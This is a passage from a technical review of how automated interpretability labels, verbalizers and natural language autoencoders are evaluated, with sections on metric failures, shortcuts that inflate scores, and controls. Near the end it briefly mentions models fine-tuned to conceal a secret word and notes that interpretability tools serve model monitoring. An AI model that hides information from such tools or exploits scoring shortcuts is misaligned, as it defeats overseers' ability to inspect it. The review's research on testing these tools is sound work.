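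One feature's label, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the marks are either on a link or on text that clearly isn't one, so the label is enough to tell them apart. In simulation, the scorer has to predict which parts of the URL activate the feature, and the label doesn't specify this.

Another label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scores 0.9 on fuzzing, because the feature is active on words like "is", but 0.43 on detection, because almost any excerpt contains such a verb. A third label describes logical operators and conjunctions. The simulator correctly picked out "plus" in "Plus my potato bread", so the label scores 0.73 on simulation. But a sentence about potato bread has little in common with a description of logical operators, and the label's embedding score is 0.43, worse than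 guessing.

A label about verbs and prepositions of movement has the opposite problem. Most of the active excerpts mention movement, so the label's embedding score is 0.74. The simulator predicted activity on the wrong words, including "waited", and the simulation score is 0.04.

Fuzzing scores correlated most strongly with human ratings of labels, with a Spearman correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method. A label with high fuzzing and low detection scores probably identifies the right words but not the contexts in which they activate the feature.

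### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

In a 2024 example from EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision because it also covers "stop" in other contexts. Narrowing the label to "'stop' after 'don't'" raises precision but lowers recall, since it misses "stop" after "won't".

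Whether a test catches a label that is too broad depends on the inactive excerpts. The table gives detection scores for four labels of the plural-animals feature, with the same five active excerpts as before and different sets of inactive ones.

| Inactive excerpts | "plural animal names" | "plural nouns" | "animal names" | "plural names of pets" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five used above | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
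| Five like "the chairs were stacked" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Five like "a horse stood alone" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The label "plural nouns" can score anywhere from perfect to no better than guessing for the same feature, depending on which inactive excerpts are used. An excerpt can show that a label is too broad only if it fits the label but does not activate the feature. Excerpts that mention a single animal can therefore show that "animal names" is too broad, but not that "plural nouns" is. The pets label is too narrow, and its score depends on the active excerpts instead. It fits only one of the five, the excerpt about stray cats, but it would score 1.00 if all five were about pets.

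With randomly chosen inactive excerpts, the score depends on how common the label's concept is. If a label fits every active excerpt and a share *q* of the inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is 1 − *q*/2. Plural nouns are common in English, and if 80% of the longer excerpts in a real test contained one, the label "plural nouns" would score 0.60 and the error would be obvious. The label "the word 'stop'" would score 0.999 if only 0.2% of them contained "stop". Random excerpts are least useful for checking labels of rare and specific features, and larger autoencoders have more of these features.

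A possible remedy is to take inactive excerpts from features with nearby directions in activation space. Paulo and colleagues cite evidence that many existing labels can't distinguish a feature from these neighbours. EleutherAI tried this remedy but did not fully account for features that are active on the same text.

The excerpts given to the explainer also affect how broad its labels are. In one case from Paulo and colleagues, the strongest activations led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things. Excerpts from the feature's whole activation range led to a broader label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest activations led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Excerpts from the whole range seem to have hidden that pattern, and the resulting vague label about words near prepositions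 and articles scored 0.54.

### Sanity checks for the metrics

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether metrics can detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. They represent a label as a list of ones and zeros showing which inputs fit it, and compare this list with the neuron's activations. In their example, a neuron is active on pets, and the inputs are pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision, so neither measure alone can identify "pet" as the best label. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. It ranks "pet" highest, with a score of 1, followed by "dog" with 0.67 and "animal" with 0.5.

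The missing labels test makes a correct label too narrow by changing half of its ones to zeros at random. The extra labels test makes it too broad by changing zeros to ones at random until it has twice as many ones. A good metric should give a lower score after either change. The table shows how often the score fell for selected metrics, on neurons from vision and language models. For the last column, the researchers used each metric to score many pairs of neurons and labels, using neurons whose function they already knew. A value of 1 means that every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect one.

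| Metric | Lower score for labels made too narrow | Lower score for labels made too broad | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
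| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve. Balanced accuracy and AUC, which are used by the scoring methods that need less compute, often fail to penalise a label that is too broad. Correlation often fails in the same way when it is calculated with top-and-random sampling, as it was for OpenAI's simulation scores.

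The failures happen mainly because features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on one excerpt in 10,000, and its label fits that excerpt and one other. Half of the label's positive predictions are wrong and its F1 is 0.67, but its balanced accuracy is 0.99995 because the one false alarm is a tiny share of the 9,999 inactive excerpts.

Switching to F1 does not help if the sample stays the same. A test with 100 random inactive excerpts has only about a 1% chance of including one of the false alarms, so the label will usually get a perfect score on any metric. But Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a fully random sample may contain no active excerpts, in which case it can't test the label at all. For this feature, 90% of random samples of 1,000 excerpts would contain no active ones.

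### Testing labels with high simulation scores

Researchers can look for false alarms directly by writing text that fits a label and checking whether the neuron is active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did this for 300 of OpenAI's labels, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For the precision test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. For the recall test, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fit the label.

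These labels belonged to the top 0.6% of neurons, but their average precision was only 0.64 and their average recall 0.50. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one labelled "color-related words" was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". The test counts any activation above zero as active, so a label that describes only the strong activations will have low recall. This can't explain the low precision, since a higher threshold would only lower it further.

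The paper also explains how a wrong label can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The error shows only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If 0.1% of passages do, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

Oikarinen and colleagues warn that an evaluation favours labels that are too narrow if its only examples that fit the label are sentences generated from it. The evaluation also needs examples found by searching real text, as in the recall test here.

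### Effects on the model's output

All of these methods test when a feature is active. A label can be right about this and wrong about what the feature does, because the text that activates a feature can be quite different from the words it makes more likely. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but makes the model more likely to produce words about war. This suggests that the feature contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The label "business competition" would do well on detection, but someone who amplified the feature to get text about business might get text about war.

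A feature's effect on the model's output can be easier to describe than the text that activates it. EleutherAI found a feature that is active on unrelated function words and punctuation but promotes "her" and "she". A correct label would be "promotes female pronouns". To predict the feature's activity from this label, the scorer would have to work out where the target model was about to use such a pronoun.

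*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the effects of neurons by swapping activations between prompts. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron labelled "years" carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers swapped groups of neurons that OpenAI's labels linked to a concept, such as numbers or places. On most tasks, this had no more effect than swapping randomly chosen neurons. Swapping neurons chosen because their activity closely tracked the concept had a much larger effect, so some neurons did carry these concepts, but the labels were a poor way to identify them. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, which suggests that neurons may be too small a unit for this kind of claim.

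Gur-Arieh and colleagues judge a label by the text that the model writes when they amplify the feature. They give the model open-ended prompts such as "I think" and collect one set of outputs with the feature amplified and two with other random features amplified. A judge then picks the set that best matches the label, and would be right a third of the time by guessing. They also test the label on inputs. A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature if the label is right and five that should not, and the label passes if the first five have the higher average activation. This test is lenient, since "plural nouns" would pass for the plural-animals feature if just one of the first five sentences mentioned dogs and the other five contained no plural animals.

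The paper also proposes two ways to write labels from a feature's effects. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into word scores, and lists the words with the highest and lowest scores. The other amplifies the feature on random prompts and lists the words whose scores change most. An explainer model then writes a label from either list. These labels usually did better on the output test, while labels based on activating text did better on the input test, with gaps of up to 15–30%. Combining all three sources did better on both tests than any one alone, except that labels already selected by simulation score remained the best on the input test.

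Intervention scoring, from Paulo and colleagues, replaces the judge's choice with a probability. The target model continues a prompt *x* twice, once normally to give a text *g* and once with the feature amplified to give a text *i*. The score is how much more probable the label *z* is after the amplified text, averaged over prompts:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

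A very strong intervention could make any feature easy to describe by forcing the model to repeat a single word. The researchers therefore compare features only at the same intervention strength, which they measure by how much the intervention changes the model's word probabilities. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature that made the model write about reputation scored only 0.6 on detection.

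Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine four measures of inputs and effects. Clarity tests whether text written from the label activates the feature more than random text does. Responsiveness and purity use real excerpts, which a language model rates for how clearly they express the concept. Responsiveness tests whether those that express it activate the feature more than those that don't, and purity tests whether the strongest activations occur only on excerpts that express it. *FADE* uses "faithfulness" in a narrower sense than usual, for the effect on output alone. If *R₀* is the share of outputs that express the concept when the feature is switched off, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest share at any tested strength, then

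$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

An increase from 10% to 40% of outputs would therefore score 0.3/0.9, or 0.33.

One feature in *FADE* responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high, probably because few of the sampled excerpts mention any other kind of belt. Clarity is low because sentences written from the label are mostly about ordinary belts, which don't activate the feature. Puri and colleagues also found that, in a set of labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 10% with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

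### Sensitivity to the corpus and the sample

Even a well-chosen metric is of little use if a feature's score changes every time researchers draw new excerpts. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They scored the same features repeatedly while changing the corpus, the random draw of activating excerpts, the explainer model or the wording of the label. They report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

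$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that each feature keeps its score whatever changes between runs, while an ICC near 0 means that the scores from one run are almost no help in predicting which features will score well in the next. Each cell gives the ICC for features of Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
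|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of excerpts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Drawing a new sample from the same corpus made the scores nearly unpredictable. Instability between corpora is easier to explain, since a feature for programming terms may have no clear meaning in Wikipedia articles, but the scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, which is worrying because it came closest to human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues. However, van der Ben and colleagues tested only one scorer and one layer of each model, and scores based on more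 excerpts per feature should be steadier.

Average scores hide much of this instability. Across four corpora, mean detection scores for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while individual features moved up and down the ranking. With about 250 features, two top-ten lists chosen at random would share 0.4 features on average. The top-ten lists from two draws overlapped by about that much for simulation, detection and purity. An engineer who picks the ten best-labelled features for closer study may therefore be choosing largely by luck.

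Researchers often use these scores to compare types of autoencoder, and the instability affects those comparisons too. For every metric and both models, the corpus, draw, explainer and wording together accounted for more of the variance than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

*C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train autoencoders, is an example of current practice. It scores 128 features per autoencoder, using 15 unseen excerpts for each. The scorer, GPT-5-mini, matched human answers 97.3% of the time, and its scores correlated with GPT-5's at 0.81 to 0.94. Both checks concern the choice of scorer, so they don't show how much the results would change with new excerpts. To measure that, van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the whole evaluation with several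 draws. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance.

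## Scores obtained without the explanation or the activation

Repeating an evaluation with new excerpts shows whether a score is stable, but a stable score may still have little to do with the explanation. To check this, researchers remove the information the test is meant to require and score the same items again. If a scorer does as well without the explanation as with it, the score is no evidence that the explanation is good.

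A well-known precedent comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the widely used SNLI dataset, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three answers. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model to choose the answer from the hypothesis alone. It was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common answer. The best system with access to both sentences scored 89.3%, so the hypothesis-only model achieved nearly two thirds of that system's improvement over always choosing the most common answer.

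Some words predicted the answer because they occurred mostly with one of the three answers. For example, if crowdworkers often used "nobody" to write a contradiction, a model could learn to choose "contradiction" whenever the word appeared. The hypothesis-only model did better than always choosing the most common answer on six of the ten datasets in the study, and on one of them it beat the best published result. Poliak and colleagues recommend reporting this baseline alongside other results on such data.

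### Fuzzing scores without the label

Chen found that the marks on the tokens in a fuzzing test often reveal the answer by themselves. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, nearly all with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. Each feature typically had 20 excerpts that activated it and five that didn't.

The problem comes from how the software crops and marks the excerpts. It cuts each active excerpt to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which therefore falls on the ninth token 91.3% of the time. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum activation, so the marks almost always include the ninth token. An inactive excerpt has no activations to mark, so the software chooses which tokens to mark at random. But it resets the random number generator before each choice, so it marks the same positions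 every time, and these almost never include the ninth token.

Inactive excerpts also have more marks than active ones, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9. Inactive excerpts get as many marks as the active excerpts have active tokens on average, rounded up. That count includes weakly active tokens, which get no mark in the active excerpts because they fall below the 30% threshold.

The table compares the scorers' balanced accuracy with that of two rules that use neither the label nor the text. One rule depends only on whether a particular position is marked, and the other only on the number of marks. Delphi is EleutherAI's current scoring software. Chen built the Delphi items without running a scorer on them.

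| Fuzzing items | Language-model scorers | One-position rule | Mark-count rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia | 0.838 | 0.979 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia | 0.794 | 0.552 | 0.981 |
| GPT-2 small, delphi | – | 0.978 | 0.944 |

The Gemma excerpts are 127 tokens long and their strongest activation can fall anywhere, so the centre position is nearly useless, but counting the marks still works. This row covers only 27 runs on 12 features. Delphi no longer centres its excerpts by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive excerpts, while active excerpts have a mark there only 4.3% of the time. Chen also found that the explainer had already seen 10 of delphi's 50 test excerpts for each feature.

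A simple bound gives the best balanced accuracy (BA) that any rule based only on the marks can reach:

$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\text{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance between the marks on active and inactive excerpts. For a yes-or-no property, it is the difference between the shares of active and inactive excerpts that have the property. If the centre token is marked in 97% of active excerpts and 1% of inactive ones, TV is 0.96 and the rule scores 0.98. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, TV is 0 and no such rule can beat guessing. Software could make the distributions match by copying the mark positions from a randomly chosen active excerpt onto each inactive one. Chen derived this remedy but did not test it.

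The centre rule's score of 0.979 depends on reconstructed mark positions. Neuronpedia's runs do not record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version was in use. If the positions on inactive excerpts were uniformly random, the centre rule would score 0.880. That is still above 0.838, but it would score higher on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a significant majority. The mark-count rule does not depend on the positions, so its score of 0.969 is more reliable.

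Scorers may not use a shortcut even if the data contains one. On a subset of 50 features, each of three scorers judged 16 items where the centre rule gave the wrong answer. They accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active excerpts that had no mark at the centre and rejected all five inactive excerpts that had one, so the centre position seldom misled them. However, the scorers did better on features where the mark-count rule also did better, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.3. This could mean that they used the number of marks, or just that both the scorers and the rule do better on features with sharply defined activity.

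### Passages and tokens in simulation scores

Similar shortcuts can raise simulation scores. On Neuronpedia's 17-token excerpts, predicting activity only on the centre token gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. OpenAI's passages are not centred this way, but they mix a neuron's strongest activations with random text, so a simulator can get a fairly good score by identifying the passages with strong activations, even if it picks the wrong tokens within them.

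Suppose a feature for plural animal names has activations 0, 8, 0, 0 on "two horses stood still" and 0, 0, 0, 0 on "rain fell all night". A simulator predicts 1 for every token of the first passage and 0 for every token of the second. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, even though it has not identified "horses".

The pooled correlation splits exactly into a part from within passages and a part from between them:

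$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-u)(1-v)} + r_b\sqrt{uv}$$

Here *r_b* is the correlation between the true and predicted averages of the passages, and *r_w* is the correlation that remains after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens. The variable *u* is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between passages, and *v* is the same share for the predictions. In the example, *u* is 1/7 and *v* is 1, so the within-passage part is zero and the whole score of 0.38 comes from differences between passages. A perfect prediction would score 1, with 0.86 from differences within passages and 0.14 from differences between them.

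Chen tested a shortcut on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release. OpenAI's files list the five strongest passages first, so Chen predicted 1 on those five and 0 elsewhere, without using the explanations. This scored 0.227, while GPT-4's published simulations had an average correlation of 0.160. GPT-4 did not have access to the order, so the result is not evidence that it used the shortcut, but it shows that a score of 0.160 can be reached without any skill at finding the right tokens.

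The split also changes how to interpret differences between simulators. Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197 on the same neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4, but 0.027 of that lead came from the between-passage part of the score and only 0.010 from the within-passage part.

To remove the position shortcut, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Each of 49 features had about five active windows and five random ones. Choosing the best single position for all features now scored only 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the correct labels, of which 0.285 came from within passages, and 0.013 when each feature was given another feature's label. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 and 0.019 in the same two conditions. This is good evidence that both simulators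 use the label. Llama's score is less impressive than it looks, though, because choosing the best position separately for each feature, using the true activations, scored 0.171.

Chen did not show that the shortcuts change which features score best. Jev's scores averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts and 0.331 on the natural windows, although the two sets also differ in length and in the share of inactive text. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73. The test was small, with one scorer and 49 features. When Chen tried the same test on artificial rankings, it began to detect a problem only when the shortcut had a weight of at least 0.6 in the scores, so it could have missed a moderate reordering.

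Training a scorer on such data is riskier because training reinforces whatever predicts the answer. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's excerpts to predict which tokens activate a feature. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same model trained with blank labels reached 0.438, 83% as high, which closely parallels the hypothesis-only result. On natural windows, the correlation for the model trained with labels fell to 0.193.

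### Labels for features of random networks

A label can be accurate, and a scorer can use it properly, even when the feature reflects nothing the target model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on versions of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

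This can happen because a random network still processes real text. It transforms each token's vector in a fixed way, so the word "file" tends to produce similar activations wherever it occurs. An autoencoder can find a feature for "file", and the label "the word 'file'" will predict its activity almost perfectly. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, so repeated occurrences of a word no longer shared a vector, and fuzzing scores fell to nearly chance.

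To see whether the features themselves differed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If *pᵢ* is the share of the total activation that falls on token *i*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A feature that is active only on "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Features of random networks tended to have lower entropy than those of trained models. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas, while the random networks' features did not become more complex.

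In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a LessWrong thread about an early version of the paper, commenters blamed the scoring method rather than the autoencoders. They argued that single-token features are the easiest to label and that random networks have many of them. One reply quoted a 2023 Anthropic test on a small model with random weights. That test also found many single-token features, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the rest.

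Heap and colleagues disagree with their critics less than the thread's tone suggests. They write that autoencoders may find more in trained models than in random ones, but that average label scores don't show the difference. They also report lower scores for random versions of the smallest models, which fits Anthropic's finding that scores separated trained one-layer networks from random ones. Reporting scores separately for features that respond to many different tokens would make the comparison more informative.

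In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the target model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point throughout training. Labels for these features predicted activity with an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still have 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point.

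The encoder in that version was also trained, and it determines when a feature is active, which is what the label has to predict. With a random, frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders as a method.

### Verbalizers compared with a reader of the input text

For a verbalizer, the obvious control is a model that receives the input text but no activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran this control on questions that earlier studies had used to test verbalizers. (A different team wrote *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.) In a typical question, the target model processes text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's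 currency from the activations. The answer counts as correct if "dollar" appears in its first 20 tokens.

The study tested Patchscopes and LIT, the verbalizer that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained on LatentQA. LIT received the activations of every token at one layer. Patchscopes received a single activation but had one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer, and was scored as correct if any attempt was correct. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of question.

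| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Same model, input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A model with only the text does at least as well, so these questions can be answered without any information from inside the target model. The verbalizers had no access to the text, so they must have got something from the activations. The target model may have retrieved "dollar" and stored it there. Or the verbalizer may have recovered "United States" from the activations and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge, which is an example of text inversion. In that case the answer would be correct even if the target model had never learned the currency.

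To test whether the activations contain enough of the input text to answer the questions, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild input text from activations. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama model. With activations from every token at layer 15, this method averaged 0.64 across the six kinds of question, compared with 0.61 for LIT at the same layer. Rebuilding the input text is therefore enough to explain LIT's accuracy on this test, though the experiment does not prove that LIT works this way.

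A second set of experiments tested whether the verbalizers' answers reflect the target model's knowledge or their own. The researchers fine-tuned the target model, but not the verbalizers, on biographies of invented people, then asked the verbalizers about those people. When each person's attributes fitted stereotypes suggested by the name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes so that the country could no longer be guessed from the name, accuracy fell to 3%. With wholly invented names and attributes, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes, although tests confirmed that the target model had learned them.

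In the reverse experiment, the researchers trained a verbalizer on the invented facts and applied it to a target model that had not learned them. The target's activations contained nothing about these people, but LIT still gave the invented answers 27% of the time on average. When the target had learned the facts too, the average was 24%. Guessing accounts for part of both figures, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in the training data. But training the target on the facts made no visible difference, which suggests that the verbalizer was mostly reporting what it had learned in its own training.

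These experiments used two models of about 8 billion parameters and methods older than NLAs and the latest activation oracles. They also tested whether a verbalizer can report facts the target has memorised, which may be harder to extract than, for example, a topic or a plan. Li and colleagues suggest a test that would work for newer verbalizers, using inputs to which the target and the verbalizer would give different answers. If the verbalizer's answer changes to match the target's when it receives the activations, it is probably reporting the target's knowledge.

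### Questions that resist text inversion

Bauer and colleagues tried to avoid the problem when they wrote new training questions for activation oracles. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, a model might be about to abandon one method of solving a geometry problem, and the question might ask which method it will try next. If the text contains no hint, a reader can only guess, but the activations may already contain the plan.

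Their benchmark, AObench, applies the same principle to its tests. In one, the oracle has to predict the answer the target model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning and forced it to respond. Another uses activations from identical tokens that followed different text, and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. An oracle that had recovered only those tokens would give the same answer both times. The test doesn't rule out text inversion entirely, because activations also carry information about earlier text, and an oracle could pass by recovering some of it.

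Evaluators therefore still need to run a text-only reader on the same questions. One AObench task is to explain why a model is about to backtrack, or revise its line of reasoning. An oracle given activations from the last 50 tokens averaged 2.10 out of 5, better than Qwen3-8B given the full text. The oracle averaged 1.26 when given only the final activation. But only the oracle had special training. When Bauer and colleagues trained a text-only model on the same objective, it performed similarly to the oracle, though they ran this comparison early in the project and do not consider it strong evidence.

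An oracle that scores the same as a text-only reader could still be useful. When the reader is a copy of the target model, it can compute much the same activations from the text, so it has access to similar information. The oracle could still show whether one particular activation contains that information, which a reader of the whole text cannot. But the oracle would offer no advantage to someone who already has the text and only wants to monitor the model.

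### Controls to report with a score

Four controls cover the problems in these studies. Each one uses the same items and the same scoring rule as the original test.

| Control | What changes | What a score as high as the original would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled explanation | The scorer gets another feature's label | The label contributes nothing to the score |
| Text-only reader | The reader gets the input text but no activations | The questions don't require information from the activations |
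| Random network | The target model has random weights | The score doesn't depend on what the model learned |
| Mismatched activation | The verbalizer gets an activation from a different input | The answers come from the question or the verbalizer's own knowledge |

A control is more demanding when the replacement is similar to the original. For a feature that is active on capital cities, a shuffled label about cooking will nearly always score badly, so if the original label beats it, that shows only that the scorer uses the label at all. Beating "names of large cities" shows that the more specific label is better. Similarly, replacing an activation from "United States" with one from "Japan" tests more than replacing it with one from a recipe. If the verbalizer is asked about the country's currency and still answers "dollar", it has probably supplied the most familiar currency.

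Researchers should also compare the results item by item. Suppose a verbalizer and a text-only reader each answer 64 of 100 questions correctly. If they are right on the same 64, the activations add nothing that the test can detect. If each is right on 15 questions that the other gets wrong, the verbalizer's 15 are worth checking for information that isn't in the text, though some will be lucky guesses. McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues used, counts only the questions that exactly one method answers correctly. A split of 15 to 15 is no evidence that either method is better, while a split of 25 to 5 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

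## Rebuilding the activation from the text

Most tests of a verbalizer need questions with known answers, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) has a built-in score that doesn't. The score measures how closely the NLA's second model, the reconstructor, can rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's explanation.

### The round trip

The verbalizer is a copy of the target model, prompted to describe a vector. The activation, rescaled to a suitable length, replaces one token in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It receives only the explanation, inside a fixed prompt. A learned linear map, with a constant vector added, converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

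Untrained copies fail at this because the verbalizer, which has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token, writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with supervised training, which they call the warm start. They cut texts off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each text and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. For a passage of Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", one listed feature is that the name needs completing. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Claude has no access to the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what the activations contain.

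Joint training needs no more summaries. Each step goes as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes explanations for a batch of activations, usually several for each one.
2. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector, and the squared distance from the original activation is the error.
3. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations with low errors.

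A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. If *V* is the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, the loss is the average error over activations *h* and explanations *z*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

The researchers scale all activations to length 1, so an activation's original length doesn't affect the score. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 2 for a vector at right angles to the original.

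The usual way to report the result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation *h̄*:

$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

If the average squared distance from the mean is 0.8 and the loss is 0.2, FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. The average cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction is then 0.9.

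FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs for three Claude models. Progress is slow because FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

FVE depends on the texts as well as the NLA. On a narrower set of texts, where the average squared distance from the mean was 0.4, the same loss of 0.2 would give an FVE of 0.5. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* therefore uses one fixed baseline when it applies an NLA to fine-tuned versions of its target model. For most lightly fine-tuned models, FVE stayed about the same or rose. For versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained to conceal a secret word, it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the secret. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which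 was retrained much more heavily, it fell so far that the NLA was unusable. A sharp drop in FVE is therefore a useful warning that an NLA is working outside its range.

### The appeal of the score

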